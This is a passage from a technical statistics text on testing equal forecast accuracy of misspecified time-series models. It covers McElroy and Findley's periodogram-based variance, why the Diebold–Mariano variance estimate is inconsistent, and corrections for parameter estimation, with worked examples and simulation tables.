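For an AR(1) with coefficient φ and one-step forecasts, g is 1 + φ² − 2φ cos λ. The only nonzero coefficients are then 1 + φ² at lag 0 and −φ at lags 1 and −1, and

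Q = (1/n) [ (1 + φ²) Σ Wₜ² − 2φ Σ WₜWₜ₋₁ ].

With φ = 0.5 and the three observations −1, 2 and 0.6, the errors are −1, 2.5 and −0.4, and their average square is 7.41/3 = 2.47. The squares of the observations sum to 5.36 and the products of neighbouring observations sum to −0.8, so Q = (1.25 × 5.36 + 0.8)/3 = 2.50.

The gap of 0.03 comes from the end of the sample. Q's sum of squares includes the extra outputs from running the filter past the last observation, with zeros for the missing data. The AR(1) has one extra output, −φWₙ, which is −0.3 in the example. Its square divided by 3 is 0.03.

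Other models can have infinitely many extra outputs, but for an invertible ARMA model the filter weights shrink geometrically. McElroy and Findley show that the expected sum of the squared extra outputs therefore stays below a fixed bound, however long the series is. The gap between Q and the average squared error is thus of order 1/n, while chance variation in the average squared error is of order 1/√n. The gap still goes to zero when multiplied by √n, so either measure gives the same limiting distribution.

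Forecasting software often uses the best linear forecast from the available observations, which differs somewhat from a forecast that sets the missing early values to zero. Findley's 1991 results on how fast such forecasts converge show that this difference is also negligible after multiplication by √n if the autocovariances of the series decay fast enough.

For a differenced series, the forecasts of interest are usually those of the original levels. Suppose the period-to-period changes follow an AR(1) with φ = 0.5 and shocks of variance 1. A forecast of the level two periods ahead adds the forecasts of the next two changes to the current level, so its error is the sum of their errors:

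εₜ₊₁ + (εₜ₊₂ + 0.5εₜ₊₁) = εₜ₊₂ + 1.5εₜ₊₁.

The variance of this error is 3.25, compared with 1.25 for a two-step forecast of the change alone. The filter for the level is still a filter of the changes, so Q has the same form with a different g. Both models must use the same differencing, and it must be correct for the data.

### The variance with fixed parameters

The numerator of the test statistic is Q₁ − Q₂. To find its limiting distribution, it is easiest to treat the parameters of both models as constants. The loss difference then factors into a product:

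e₁ₜ² − e₂ₜ² = vₜwₜ, with vₜ = e₁ₜ + e₂ₜ and wₜ = e₁ₜ − e₂ₜ.

Under the null hypothesis this product has mean zero. A central limit theorem for correlated data gives √n times its average a normal limit, with variance equal to the long-run variance of vₜwₜ. That requires the covariance between vₜwₜ and vₜ₊ᵣwₜ₊ᵣ, which involves the expected product of four variables. If the series is Gaussian, such an expectation reduces to products of covariances:

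E(abcd) = E(ab)E(cd) + E(ac)E(bd) + E(ad)E(bc).

With a = vₜ, b = wₜ, c = vₜ₊ᵣ and d = wₜ₊ᵣ, the first term is the product of the two means, which the covariance subtracts. Adding the other two terms over all lags gives

V_c = Σ [ γ_vv(r) γ_ww(r) + γ_vw(r) γ_vw(−r) ], summed over all positive and negative r.

The subscripts show which two series each covariance involves, and the c in V_c stands for constant parameters.

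This formula comes from research on exchange rates. Meese and Rogoff (1985), in *Was it Real?*, introduced a test of out-of-sample fit that remains valid when long-horizon forecasts overlap. The published version, Meese and Rogoff (1988), appears to be the earliest article to derive the limiting distribution and give an estimate of its variance, according to McElroy and Findley. Findley derived an equivalent limit in 1991 without knowing of this work. Diebold and Mariano presented the test in 1995, crediting Meese and Rogoff, and it became known as the Diebold–Mariano test.

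The covariance sum is simpler when written in terms of frequency. Let H₁(λ) and H₂(λ) be the two error filters as complex functions of frequency, so g₁ = |H₁|² and g₂ = |H₂|². A bar denotes the complex conjugate. The argument, which McElroy and Findley give in an appendix, has four steps.

1. By Parseval's identity, a sum of products of covariances over all lags equals an integral of products of spectral densities. This gives V_c = (1/2π) ∫ ( f_vv f_ww + f_vw² ) dλ.
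2. Since vₜ and wₜ are both filtered versions of Wₜ, their cross-spectral density f_vw is f × A, where A = (H₁ + H₂)(H̄₁ − H̄₂). Similarly, f_vv f_ww is f² × |A|².
3. Multiplying out A gives g₁ − g₂ plus an imaginary part, ib. Then |A|² = (g₁ − g₂)² + b², and A² = (g₁ − g₂)² − b² + 2i(g₁ − g₂)b. In the sum of the two, b² cancels.
4. The remaining imaginary term has opposite signs at λ and −λ, while f² has the same value at both, so the term integrates to zero.

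What remains is

V_c = (1/π) ∫ f(λ)² ( g₁(λ) − g₂(λ) )² dλ.

The behaviour of the periodogram explains why f appears squared. In a large sample, the values of I(λ) at the frequencies 2πj/n between zero and π are nearly independent, and each has a standard deviation of about f(λ). Q₁ − Q₂ is approximately an average of these values with weights g₁ − g₂, so its variance depends on the squares of f and g₁ − g₂. Its limit is normal because the average involves many nearly independent terms.

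The product f × g₁ is the spectral density of model 1's forecast errors, and f × g₂ is that of model 2's. By Parseval's identity, V_c is therefore twice the sum, over all lags (positive, negative and zero), of the squared differences between the two models' error autocovariances. When the models are equally accurate, their error variances are equal, so the lag-zero term is zero and V_c comes entirely from differences in the errors' autocorrelations. If both models' errors were white noise with the same variance, V_c would be zero.

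### Assumptions

For the result with fixed parameters, McElroy and Findley assume that the series, after any differencing, is stationary and Gaussian with mean zero, and that its past does not determine its future exactly. Each model must have a unique pseudo-true value inside its permitted range, and its spectral density and error filter function must vary continuously with its parameters. The two error filter functions must also differ, because otherwise V_c is zero. Under these conditions, and with the null hypothesis true,

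√n (Q₁ − Q₂)/√V_c

has a standard normal limit. A usable test also needs a consistent estimate of V_c, since f is unknown.

The limiting variance is V_c even without the Gaussian assumption, provided the series is a linear filter of independent shocks from any distribution with a finite fourth moment. When the models are equally accurate, each squared shock, except those near the ends of the sample, adds the same total to both models' squared errors. The squared shocks therefore cancel in the difference, leaving only products of different shocks. The variance of these products depends on the variance of the shocks but not on the shape of their distribution. The rare, large shocks described earlier would therefore not change the limiting variance, but they would make convergence to a normal distribution much slower.

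Dependence between the shocks is a more serious problem. In many financial series, the shocks are uncorrelated but large ones tend to come in runs. Products of neighbouring shocks then vary more than the formula allows, and V_c is usually too small. McElroy excludes such series by assuming that all fourth-order cumulants are zero, which means expected products of four values follow the Gaussian rule. Findley's 1991 result requires only that cumulants of every order exist and have finite sums over all lags. Its variance is the long-run variance of the loss differences, which allows for this kind of dependence.

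### The variance in the running example

In the running example, f(λ) = 49/36 + cos λ + cos 2λ. Both models have a pseudo-true coefficient of ρ = 18/49, or 0.367, and their one-step error filter functions are

g₁ = 1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos λ and g₂ = 1 + ρ² − 2ρ cos 2λ.

The difference, g₁ − g₂, is 2ρ(cos 2λ − cos λ). Multiplying it by f and replacing each squared cosine with cos² x = (1 + cos 2x)/2 gives

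f(g₁ − g₂) = −cos λ + 0.633 cos 2λ + 0.367 cos 4λ.

The constant term of this expression is the difference between the mean squared errors. It is zero, as the null hypothesis requires. To find V_c, square the expression, integrate from −π to π and divide by π. Products of different cosines integrate to zero, and each squared cosine integrates to π, so V_c is the sum of the squared coefficients:

V_c = 1² + 0.633² + 0.367² = 1.535.

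Its square root is 1.239, the limiting standard deviation used in the earlier examples.

The error autocovariances give the same result:

| Lag | AR(1) errors | Gapped AR(2) errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.177 | 1.177 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.116 | 0.384 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.067 | 0.316 |
| 3 | −0.184 | −0.184 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.184 | 0.184 |

The squared differences add up to 0.384. The formula counts each lag in both directions and doubles the total, so V_c is 4 × 0.384, or 1.535. Lag 1 contributes the most, as the AR(1) leaves a slight negative correlation in its errors there and the gapped AR(2) leaves a clear positive one.

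Meese and Rogoff's covariance sum also agrees. The term at lag zero is 1.0405, the terms at lags 1 to 3, counted in both directions, add 0.4946, and the terms at longer lags are zero. About a third of the variance therefore comes from covariances between loss differences in different periods.

The same calculation works at longer horizons. Two steps ahead, with the same coefficients,

f(g₁ − g₂) = 0.074 + 0.116 cos λ + 0.516 cos 2λ + 0.232 cos 3λ + 0.232 cos 4λ.

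The constant is no longer zero, because the gapped AR(2) forecasts better at this horizon. A squared constant counts twice in V_c, so V_c is 0.398 and its square root is 0.631. With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.063, and the true gap of 0.074 is about 1.2 standard errors. These figures treat the coefficients as fixed. Estimating them doesn't change the limiting variance at one step, but it generally does at longer horizons.

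### The variance of the log-likelihood version

When both average squared errors are close to their common limit J, the statistic log σ̂₁² − log σ̂₂² is approximately (σ̂₁² − σ̂₂²)/J, because a small change in σ̂² changes log σ̂² by about 1/J times as much. Its limiting variance is therefore V_c/J² rather than V_c.

McElroy obtains the same variance in the form

(1/π) ∫ f² ( 1/f₁ − 1/f₂ )² dλ,

where f₁ and f₂ are the two models' spectral densities at their pseudo-true values. Since f₁ = J/g₁ and f₂ = J/g₂ when the models tie, this equals V_c/J².

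In the running example, J is 1.177 and J² is 1.386, so the variance is 1.535/1.386 = 1.107 and the standard deviation is 1.052. In the opening example, the log and squared-error versions both give a t-ratio of −1.21 to two decimal places.

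## Why the usual variance estimate fails, and a consistent one

The limiting variance V_c depends on the spectral density of the series, which the analyst must estimate. The usual estimate sums covariances of the forecast errors only up to lag h − 1. When both models are incorrect, it generally converges to the wrong value.

### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Diebold and Mariano presented their test in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy* (1995). The statistic is the average loss difference divided by an estimated standard error, √(V̂_DM/n). McElroy and Findley give the variance estimate as

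V̂_DM = ĉ(0) + 2 Σ (1 − r/n) ĉ(r), summed over r from 1 to h − 1.

Here ĉ(r) is the lag-r term of Meese and Rogoff's formula for V_c, with sample covariances of vₜ (the sum of the two models' errors) and wₜ (their difference) in place of the true ones. The formula sums over all lags, but V̂_DM includes only the lag-0 term for one-step forecasts and the terms at lags −1, 0 and 1 for two-step forecasts.

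An analyst can also compute the autocovariances of the loss differences directly and stop at the same lag. With Gaussian data, both versions converge to V_DM, the sum above with true covariances and without the factor 1 − r/n.

### The argument for stopping at lag h − 1

The case for the cutoff has three steps.

1. The errors of the best h-step forecast form a moving average of order at most h − 1, so they are uncorrelated at lags of h or more.
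2. Both models produce the best forecast.
3. The series vₜ and wₜ therefore have no covariances at lags of h or more, and the omitted terms are all zero.

The first step is correct and the third follows from the other two, but the second fails whenever the test is useful. A series has only one best linear forecast from its own past. If both models produce it, their forecasts are identical, so wₜ is zero in every period and V_c is zero. The t-ratio then has no standard normal limit.

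Assuming that only one model produces the best forecast does not help. Findley's argument for one-step forecasts also holds at longer horizons, so the other model's mean squared error is larger by the mean squared difference between the two forecasts. If the models are equally accurate, this mean squared difference is zero and the forecasts are again identical. Therefore, if the null hypothesis is true and V_c is positive, neither model produces the best forecast, and the argument does not imply that the later covariances are zero.

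McElroy and Findley say that V_DM equals V_c only in very special situations, and they give two examples. In one, both models contain the correct model as a special case, so both variances are zero. In the other, the series is a moving average of order less than h. For instance, when they compared an AR(1) with an MA(1) as two-step forecasters of an MA(1) series with coefficient 0.8, both limiting standard deviations were 0.925. But this second equality is not exact for every pair of models. If an AR(2) replaces the MA(1) model, V_DM is about 0.3% larger than V_c.

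### How large the error is

In the running example, the variance of vₜ is 4.477 and the variance of wₜ is 0.232. Their covariance is the difference between the two mean squared errors, which is zero, so

V_DM = 4.477 × 0.232 ≈ 1.041.

Its square root is the 1.020 given earlier, so the t-ratios are 1.215 times too large. In large samples, a two-sided test at the nominal 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 10.7% of the time, and a one-sided test does so about 8.8% of the time.

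The omitted correlations are individually small, but together they raise the long-run variance by 48%. The autocorrelations of the loss differences are 0.11, 0.09 and 0.04 at lags 1 to 3, and zero after that. All three are positive, and each counts twice in the long-run variance. An analyst who checked for correlation would probably not find any, because with 100 observations, sample autocorrelations have a standard error of about 0.1.

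Positive correlation in the loss differences also makes a real difference in accuracy harder to detect, even with the right variance. Coroneo and Iacone (2025) show in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* that the power of the Diebold–Mariano test falls as this dependence increases.

The running example is not an unlucky choice. For any MA(2) series that these two models forecast equally well one step ahead,

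V_c − V_DM = 4γ(2)² ρ₂² (5 − 4ρ₂ + ρ₂²),

which is positive unless ρ₂ is zero. The usual test therefore rejects too often along both curves of ties described earlier. The problem is worst when the second moving average coefficient is close to 1. The t-ratios are then about 35% too large, and a nominal 5% test rejects nearly 15% of the time.

For other pairs of models, the usual variance estimate can be too large. McElroy and Findley compared one-step-ahead forecasts from an AR(1) and the correct MA(1) on an MA(1) series with coefficient 0.8, and found that √V_c was 0.937 and √V_DM was 1.060. The usual statistic is then too small, and the test loses power.

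The usual variance estimate seems to err in both directions in McElroy and Findley's real data. They fitted an AR(1) and an MA(1) to the period-to-period changes of several textbook series. For 226 temperature readings from a chemical process, the one-step Diebold–Mariano statistic was −5.03 in favour of the AR(1), but with a consistent estimate of V_c it was −2.78. For 197 concentration readings, the Diebold–Mariano statistic was 1.86 in favour of the MA(1), which is not significant in a two-sided 5% test, but the consistent estimate gave a significant 2.56.

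An obvious remedy is to keep more lags, as kernel estimates with larger bandwidths do, but the analyst then has to decide how many.

### Findley's autoregressive estimate

Findley faced the same problem in 1990 with the log-likelihood version of the test, which needs the long-run variance of the scaled loss differences, with each model's squared error divided by its mean. Findley computed this series from the two fitted models and fitted an autoregression to it, using AIC to choose an order p of up to √n. The long-run variance of an autoregression has a simple formula, which extends the one given earlier for an AR(1):

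s² / (1 − a₁ − … − aₚ)²,

where a₁ to aₚ are the fitted coefficients and s² is the variance of the shocks. A short autoregression can imply correlations at every lag, so this estimate has no fixed cutoff.

The method can work well. With the true autocorrelations of the loss differences in the running example, a first-order autoregression gives a long-run variance of 1.29 and a second-order one gives 1.52, close to the correct 1.535. But correlations this weak are hard to detect in a short series. With 100 observations, selecting the order by AIC can easily give order zero, and the estimate is then the ordinary variance of the loss differences, which converges to V_DM.

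Findley expected the estimate to be consistent because earlier work had proved this for autoregressions fitted to an observed series. Here, however, the analyst has only an approximation to the series, computed with estimated parameters. For comparisons between autoregressions with gaps, Findley could prove only that, if the order p stays fixed, the coefficients fitted to the approximate series converge to the same values as those fitted to the exact series.

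This was not enough. A fixed order generally gives the wrong long-run variance even in the limit, as the 1.29 above illustrates, and the models Findley wanted to compare, for 40 economic series, had moving average terms. Findley considered the result inadequate for those applications and left out the proof.

A few extreme forecast errors often made the ordinary test statistic misleadingly small, as they did for the shipments of fats and oils. Suppose 99 loss differences have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, so the t-ratio is about 2.5. Adding one loss difference of 20 raises the mean to 0.45, which should strengthen the case for model 2. But it also raises the standard deviation to 2.2, so the t-ratio falls to 2.0.

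Findley therefore used two robust versions, which give extreme values less weight. One estimated the autoregression's coefficients and scale robustly. The other used that autoregression to clean the series, then smoothed the periodogram of what was left. Findley notes that differences of squared errors have heavier tails than a normal distribution even if the errors are normal, so some protection of this kind is useful even with well-behaved data.

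For one series, the two robust versions gave statistics on either side of the one-sided 5% critical value of 1.645. The first gave 1.88 and the second gave 1.60. Findley's plot of the log-likelihood difference was inconclusive for that series, which fits the smaller value better.

Robust estimates also have a more basic weakness. If large shocks are a normal part of the series, they affect the numerator fully but the denominator only partly. The variance of the ratio is then above 1, and the test rejects too often. Findley had no proof that the robust estimates are consistent either.

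### Squaring the periodogram

McElroy and Findley's estimate starts from the formula that expresses V_c as an integral of f²(g₁ − g₂)². The fitted models give g₁ and g₂, so only f² is unknown. The natural substitute for f² is the squared periodogram, I(λ)², but its expected value is about twice f².

At any frequency between zero and π, the periodogram I is the sum of two squares, one from the cosine part of the data and one from the sine part. In large samples, the two parts are approximately independent normal variables with mean zero and variance f/2, so I has mean f and variance f², approximately. The expected value of I² is the variance of I plus the square of its mean, which is approximately f² + f² = 2f².

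Dividing I² by two corrects for this. The estimate is

V̂_c = (1/2π) ∫ I(λ)² ( g₁(λ) − g₂(λ) )² dλ.

At a single frequency, I² is a very noisy estimate of 2f², with a standard deviation more than twice its mean. The integral averages it over about n/2 nearly independent frequencies, so the noise averages out as n grows. McElroy and Findley prove that V̂_c converges to V_c whether or not the null hypothesis is true. The analyst does not have to choose a cutoff, an autoregressive order or a degree of smoothing. For one-step-ahead forecasts, V̂_c also provides the consistent variance estimate that Findley's 1990 test lacked.

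V̂_c converges slowly, though. If we treat the frequencies as independent, the standard deviation of V̂_c in the running example is roughly half its mean with 100 observations and about a sixth of its mean with 1,000.

The integral in the estimate equals a sum over lags, which is easier to compute. The steps below show the calculation for the two models in the running example, with coefficients φ and θ.

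1. Compute the sample autocovariances γ̂ₖ of the series at every lag from 0 to n − 1, and set them to zero beyond that.
2. For the AR(1), compute the implied autocovariances of its errors, (1 + φ²)γ̂ₖ − φ(γ̂ₖ₋₁ + γ̂ₖ₊₁).
3. For the gapped AR(2), compute (1 + θ²)γ̂ₖ − θ(γ̂ₖ₋₂ + γ̂ₖ₊₂).
4. Subtract the second set from the first, square each difference, and add up the squares over all positive and negative lags.

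The difference at lag zero is Q₁ − Q₂, the numerator of the test. The three observations from the earlier example, −1, 2 and 0.6, are far too few for a test but enough to illustrate the arithmetic. Their sample autocovariances are 1.787, −0.267 and −0.2. With both coefficients equal to 0.5, the differences at lags 0 to 4 are 0.07, −0.93, 1.03, −0.03 and −0.10, and V̂_c is 3.85.

For other ARIMA models, McElroy and Findley write V̂_c as a weighted sum of products of sample autocovariances. The weights come from g₁², g₂² and g₁g₂. Each of these has the form of an ARMA spectral density, so standard software can compute them.

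The sum over lags gives another explanation for the factor of two. V_c is twice the sum of the squared differences between the two models' error autocovariances, but step 4 adds up the squared sample differences without doubling them. Each sample difference contains a sampling error with a variance of order 1/n, and there are about 2n lags, so the sum of the squared errors does not vanish. In large samples, it equals the sum of the true squared differences, which brings the total in step 4 to V_c.

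### The price of the estimate

V̂_c estimates V_c consistently, but V_c is the right variance only under certain conditions. McElroy and Findley assume a Gaussian series, but they would relax this if the analyst fits the models by minimising the discrepancy D with the periodogram instead of by exact maximum likelihood. For V_c to be right, it is enough that the fourth-order cumulants are zero or, under the null hypothesis, that the shocks are independent. As explained earlier, V_c is usually too small when large shocks come in runs.

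The error can be as serious as the one that V̂_c was meant to remove. Suppose each shock in the running example is normal given the past, with variance 0.7 plus 0.3 times the square of the previous shock. The shocks are still uncorrelated with variance 1, so the autocovariances and V_c do not change, and the models remain equally accurate. But the product of two neighbouring shocks now has variance 1.82 instead of 1, and the true limiting variance of the test's numerator is 2.46, while V_c is 1.54. A nominal 5% test based on V_c rejects about 12% of the time, slightly more often than the usual test does with Gaussian shocks.

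With financial series, an analyst therefore has good reason to estimate the variance directly from the loss differences, which does not require the Gaussian rule.

### The 2010 size study

McElroy and Findley checked their tests on 1,000 simulated Gaussian series at each of three lengths, 50, 100 and 200 observations. They used the process and the two models of the running example, with one-step forecasts, so the null hypothesis was true. They compared three statistics that have the same numerator but use different variance estimates, V̂, V̂_c and V̂_DM. V̂ allows for the estimation of the models' parameters. For one-step forecasts, V̂ and V̂_c have the same limit.

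The table shows how often one-sided tests rejected the null hypothesis. In each pair of percentages, the first is for rejections in favour of the AR(1) and the second for rejections in favour of the gapped AR(2).

| Nominal level | Observations | V̂ | V̂_c | V̂_DM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 4.7 / 2.2 | 4.5 / 1.8 | 5.1 / 2.5 |
| 5% | 100 | 5.7 / 3.5 | 5.4 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 5.1 |
| 5% | 200 | 4.2 / 4.1 | 4.2 / 3.9 | 6.4 / 7.0 |
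| 10% | 50 | 11.9 / 6.0 | 11.5 / 5.5 | 13.6 / 6.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 9.3 / 10.6 | 10.5 / 8.9 | 13.7 / 11.9 |
| 10% | 200 | 9.3 / 9.1 | 9.2 / 9.0 | 13.5 / 12.5 |

With 1,000 series, these percentages have standard errors of about 0.7 points at the 5% level and 0.9 at the 10% level. At 200 observations, the tests using the two consistent estimates reject slightly less often than the nominal level, and the test using V̂_DM rejects clearly more often. The V̂_DM test has still not reached its large-sample rejection rates of 8.8% and 14.6%. At 50 observations, all three tests reject too rarely in favour of the gapped AR(2), which partly hides the error in V̂_DM.

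The two tails differ because the standard error depends on the same sample autocorrelations as the numerator. Suppose the first two sample autocorrelations of 100 observations are 0.45 and 0.28, and the sample variance equals the true variance. The average loss difference is then −0.169 and the Diebold–Mariano statistic is −1.65, just enough to reject at the one-sided 5% level. If the two autocorrelations are swapped, the average loss difference is +0.169, but the two forecasts differ more, so the estimated standard error is larger and the statistic is only 1.49.

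McElroy and Findley conclude that none of the tests has a grossly wrong size and that the one using V̂ performs best. The evidence that V̂ is best is thin, since the results for V̂ and V̂_c differ by less than two percentage points throughout the table. The case against V̂_DM is stronger, because the error in the simulation is in the same direction as the calculated error. But the study covers only one series, one pair of models and one horizon.

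### The dispute over the 1995 simulation

Diebold and Mariano reported a size study in 1995 that McElroy and Findley argue is invalid because it assumes a series that cannot exist. In that study, the two-step errors of the two forecasts are different MA(1) series with the same coefficient, ω, which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose that both forecasts come from models of a single series Wₜ.

1. A model's two-step errors are a filtered version of Wₜ. If they form an MA(1), they equal uₜ + ωuₜ₋₁ for some white noise uₜ.
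2. Under a mild condition on the model, we can reverse both filters. This expresses Wₜ in terms of present and past values of uₜ, and uₜ in terms of present and past values of Wₜ.
3. White noise with both properties must be the error of the best one-step forecast of Wₜ, and there is only one such series.
4. The same argument applies to the other model, so uₜ is the same for both. Since ω is also the same, their two-step errors are identical, which contradicts the assumption that they differ.

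The argument is sound for two models that forecast a series from its own past. But the 1995 test starts from forecast errors and does not require such models, as *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* also points out in defence of the test. Forecasters with different information can produce exactly the errors that the simulation assumes.

Suppose the outcome is the sum of three independent MA(1) series, Aₜ, Bₜ and Cₜ, with the same coefficient and variance. One forecaster learns Aₜ two periods ahead and the other learns Bₜ. Neither can predict the rest, so their errors are Bₜ + Cₜ and Aₜ + Cₜ. These are distinct MA(1) series with the same coefficient and variance. The loss differences have a nonzero long-run variance and are uncorrelated beyond lag 1, so the cutoff at lag h − 1 is correct, and the Diebold–Mariano statistic has a standard normal limit.

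The simulation is therefore a fair check of the test for forecasters like these. It cannot show how the test behaves with two incorrect models of one series, because the simulated errors are constructed to satisfy the cutoff. McElroy and Findley knew of no series for which the Diebold–Mariano statistic comparing two such models has a standard normal limit under the null hypothesis.

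## The effect of estimating the models' parameters

The variance V_c is calculated as if each model's coefficients were constants, but they are estimates and differ from sample to sample. For one-step-ahead forecasts, this extra variation is negligible in large samples. At longer horizons it usually matters, and the correct limiting variance, V, can be much smaller or much larger than V_c.

### How estimation error enters the comparison

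Let θ̂ be a model's estimated parameters and θ₀ their pseudo-true values. Write Q(θ) for the periodogram measure of the model's average squared h-step error, and J(θ) for the mean squared error to which it converges. When θ̂ is close to θ₀,

Q(θ̂) ≈ Q(θ₀) + b′(θ̂ − θ₀).

Here b is the gradient of J at θ₀, which contains the slope of J with respect to each parameter. The product b′(θ̂ − θ₀) multiplies each slope by the error in that parameter's estimate and adds up the results.

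The chance variation in Q(θ₀) is of order 1/√n, and V_c accounts for it. The estimation error θ̂ − θ₀ is also of order 1/√n, so the second term matters as much in large samples unless b is zero. The approximation leaves out terms of order 1/n, which vanish in large samples even after multiplication by √n. West's 1996 correction for held-out data uses a similar expansion.

For one-step forecasts, b is zero because the pseudo-true value minimises the mean squared one-step error, and every slope is zero at a minimum inside the permitted range. V therefore equals V_c, as McElroy and Findley point out.

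In the running example, the AR(1)'s mean squared one-step error is 1.177 + 1.361(φ − 0.367)². With 100 observations, the estimate of φ has a standard error of about 0.12. An estimate that is 0.1 too high raises the mean squared error by 0.014, while the standard error of the average loss difference is 0.124. With 10,000 observations, estimation errors are about a tenth as large. An estimate that is 0.01 too high raises the mean squared error by 0.00014, while the standard error of the average loss difference is 0.0124. The effect of estimation therefore shrinks relative to that standard error as the sample grows.

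Two steps ahead, the slope of the AR(1)'s mean squared error at the same coefficient is −0.465, so a coefficient that is 0.1 too high lowers the mean squared error by about 0.04. The standard error with fixed coefficients is only 0.063. More data does not help, because both figures shrink at the same rate.

An analyst could make the slope zero at two steps by choosing the coefficient that minimises the two-step error. But in the running example, this would give the AR(1) and the gapped AR(2) the same two-step forecasts in the limit, and the variance would be zero.

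### McElroy and Findley's theorem

To calculate V, we need to know how the estimation error depends on the data. The fitted parameters minimise the discrepancy D with the periodogram I in place of f, so the derivative of that discrepancy is zero at θ̂. Expanding this condition around θ₀ gives

θ̂ − θ₀ ≈ M⁻¹ × (1/2π) ∫ (I − f) ∇f_θ / f_θ² dλ,

where ∇f_θ contains the derivatives of the model's spectral density with respect to its parameters, and M is the Hessian, or matrix of second derivatives, of D.

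The estimation error is therefore a weighted integral of I − f, just as the chance variation in Q(θ₀) is. Multiplying it by b′ and adding the two together changes the weight at each frequency from g to g + p. This is how the correction enters McElroy and Findley's Theorem 1, which states that

√n [ (Q̂₁ − Q̂₂) − (J₁ − J₂) ]

has a normal limit with mean zero and variance

V = (1/π) ∫ f² ( g₁ + p₁ − g₂ − p₂ )² dλ.

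Q̂₁ and Q̂₂ are the two models' error measures at their fitted parameters, and J₁ and J₂ are their mean squared errors at the pseudo-true values. For each model,

- p(λ) = b′ M⁻¹ ∇f_θ(λ) / f_θ(λ)² is the correction for estimation;
- b = (1/2π) ∫ f ∇g dλ is the gradient of the mean squared h-step error;
- M = ∇∇′D(θ) is the Hessian of the discrepancy between the model and the true spectral density.

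All of these are evaluated at the pseudo-true values. The variance estimate replaces those values with the fitted ones and f with the periodogram, and it divides the squared periodogram by two, as V̂_c does:

V̂ = (1/2π) ∫ I² ( ĝ₁ + p̂₁ − ĝ₂ − p̂₂ )² dλ.

V̂ is consistent whether or not the models are equally accurate. If they are equally accurate and V is positive, (Q̂₁ − Q̂₂)/√(V̂/n) has a standard normal limit.

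For one-step forecasts, V̂ and V̂_c are exactly equal if the analyst fits the models by minimising D with the periodogram, because the estimated gradient is then zero too. If the analyst uses exact maximum likelihood instead, V̂ and V̂_c should be close in samples of reasonable length.

The theorem keeps the assumptions of the fixed-parameter result. These include a Gaussian series, correct differencing and a unique pseudo-true value inside each model's parameter set, which must be closed, bounded and convex. To allow for estimation, the theorem also requires each model's spectral density and error filter function to have continuous second derivatives with respect to the parameters, and the Hessian M to be invertible at the pseudo-true value.

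The smoothness conditions hold for invertible ARIMA models whose autoregressive and moving average parts have no common factor. The conditions on the pseudo-true value and the Hessian also hold if the model is correct or close enough to correct. McElroy and Findley expect the Hessian to be nonsingular in most other cases where the pseudo-true value is unique.

M can be singular, though. Suppose an analyst fits an MA(1) to the series Wₜ = −0.5Wₜ₋₂ + εₜ. The pseudo-true coefficient is zero and unique, but near zero the mean squared error is proportional to 1 + τ⁴/2, where τ is the coefficient. The second derivative is therefore zero at the minimum, so M has no inverse and the estimate converges more slowly than the theorem requires.

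For exact maximum likelihood, McElroy and Findley also require the first derivative of the model's spectral density to be bounded and to stay away from zero. Taken literally, this excludes the AR(1), whose derivative with respect to φ is zero at the frequency where cos λ = φ. They may have meant that the density itself must stay away from zero.

V̂ takes much more work to compute than V̂_c because it needs first and second derivatives of the model's spectral density. McElroy and Findley reduce these to ARMA autocovariances in their appendix. For a model with gaps, such as the gapped AR(2), they keep only the derivatives for the estimated coefficients. They also warn that M is not the Fisher information matrix, the usual measure of how precisely the data determine a correct model's parameters.

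### A two-step example

We can compare two-step forecasts from an AR(1) and an MA(1) for the MA(1) series Wₜ = εₜ + 0.5εₜ₋₁, with shocks of variance 1. The autocovariances at lags 0, 1 and 2 are 1.25, 0.5 and 0, so the AR(1)'s pseudo-true coefficient is 0.5/1.25 = 0.4.

The MA(1) is correct and forecasts zero two steps ahead. Its error is Wₜ, whatever its coefficient, so its gradient is zero. The AR(1)'s error is Wₜ − φ²Wₜ₋₂, with mean square

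J(φ) = 1.25(1 + φ⁴).

At φ = 0.4, the AR(1)'s mean squared two-step forecast error is 1.282, compared with 1.25 for the MA(1). Its derivative with respect to φ is 4 × 1.25 × 0.4³ = 0.32, so an estimate of φ above 0.4 makes the AR(1)'s two-step forecasts worse.

For an AR(1), the correction simplifies to p(λ) = b(cos λ − φ)/γ(0), which in this case is 0.256 cos λ − 0.102. With fixed coefficients, the weight is

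g₁ − g₂ = 0.026 − 0.32 cos 2λ.

Adding the correction changes it to

−0.077 + 0.256 cos λ − 0.32 cos 2λ.

Multiplying each weight by f = 1.25 + cos λ, squaring the product, integrating from −π to π and dividing by π gives V_c = 0.206 and V = 0.109. Their square roots, 0.454 and 0.329, are the limiting standard deviations that McElroy and Findley report.

Estimating the coefficient cuts the variance almost in half because the effect of estimation tends to offset other chance variation. For this series, samples with high autocorrelation at lag 1 also tend to have high autocorrelation at lag 2. The high lag-1 value raises the estimate of φ, which makes the AR(1)'s two-step forecasts worse, but the high lag-2 value makes them better because they assume a positive correlation at that lag.

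For example, suppose the sample variance is 1.25 and the first two sample autocorrelations are 0.5 and 0.1 instead of 0.4 and 0. With φ fixed at 0.4, the difference in average squared errors is −0.008, which wrongly favours the AR(1). With φ estimated as 0.5, the difference is 0.016, which is closer to the true difference of 0.032.

In general, V is V_c plus the variance caused by estimation plus twice the covariance between the two sources of variation. The table breaks V down for three two-step comparisons. The MA(2) series in the last row has coefficients 0.25 and 0.5.

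| Series | Models | V_c | Twice the covariance | Variance from estimation | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MA(1) above | AR(1), MA(1) | 0.206 | −0.161 | 0.064 | 0.109 |
| Running example | AR(1), gapped AR(2) | 0.398 | −0.244 | 0.291 | 0.446 |
| Another MA(2) | AR(1), MA(1) | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.329 | 0.491 |

In the running example, the offsetting only partly makes up for the variance that estimation adds, so the standard error with 100 observations rises from 0.063 to 0.067. In the last row, the covariance is positive, and V is about seven times V_c.

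### Rivers and Vuong's general framework

Rivers and Vuong (2002) accounted for estimation in tests that use in-sample errors before McElroy and Findley did. Their paper, *Model selection tests for nonlinear dynamic models*, generalised Vuong's earlier tests for independent data. The framework covers dependent data, nonlinear models and most common methods of estimation. The models may be incorrect, and an analyst can compare them by mean squared prediction error or other measures besides the likelihood. The statistic is again a t-ratio, based on the difference between the two models' measures of fit.

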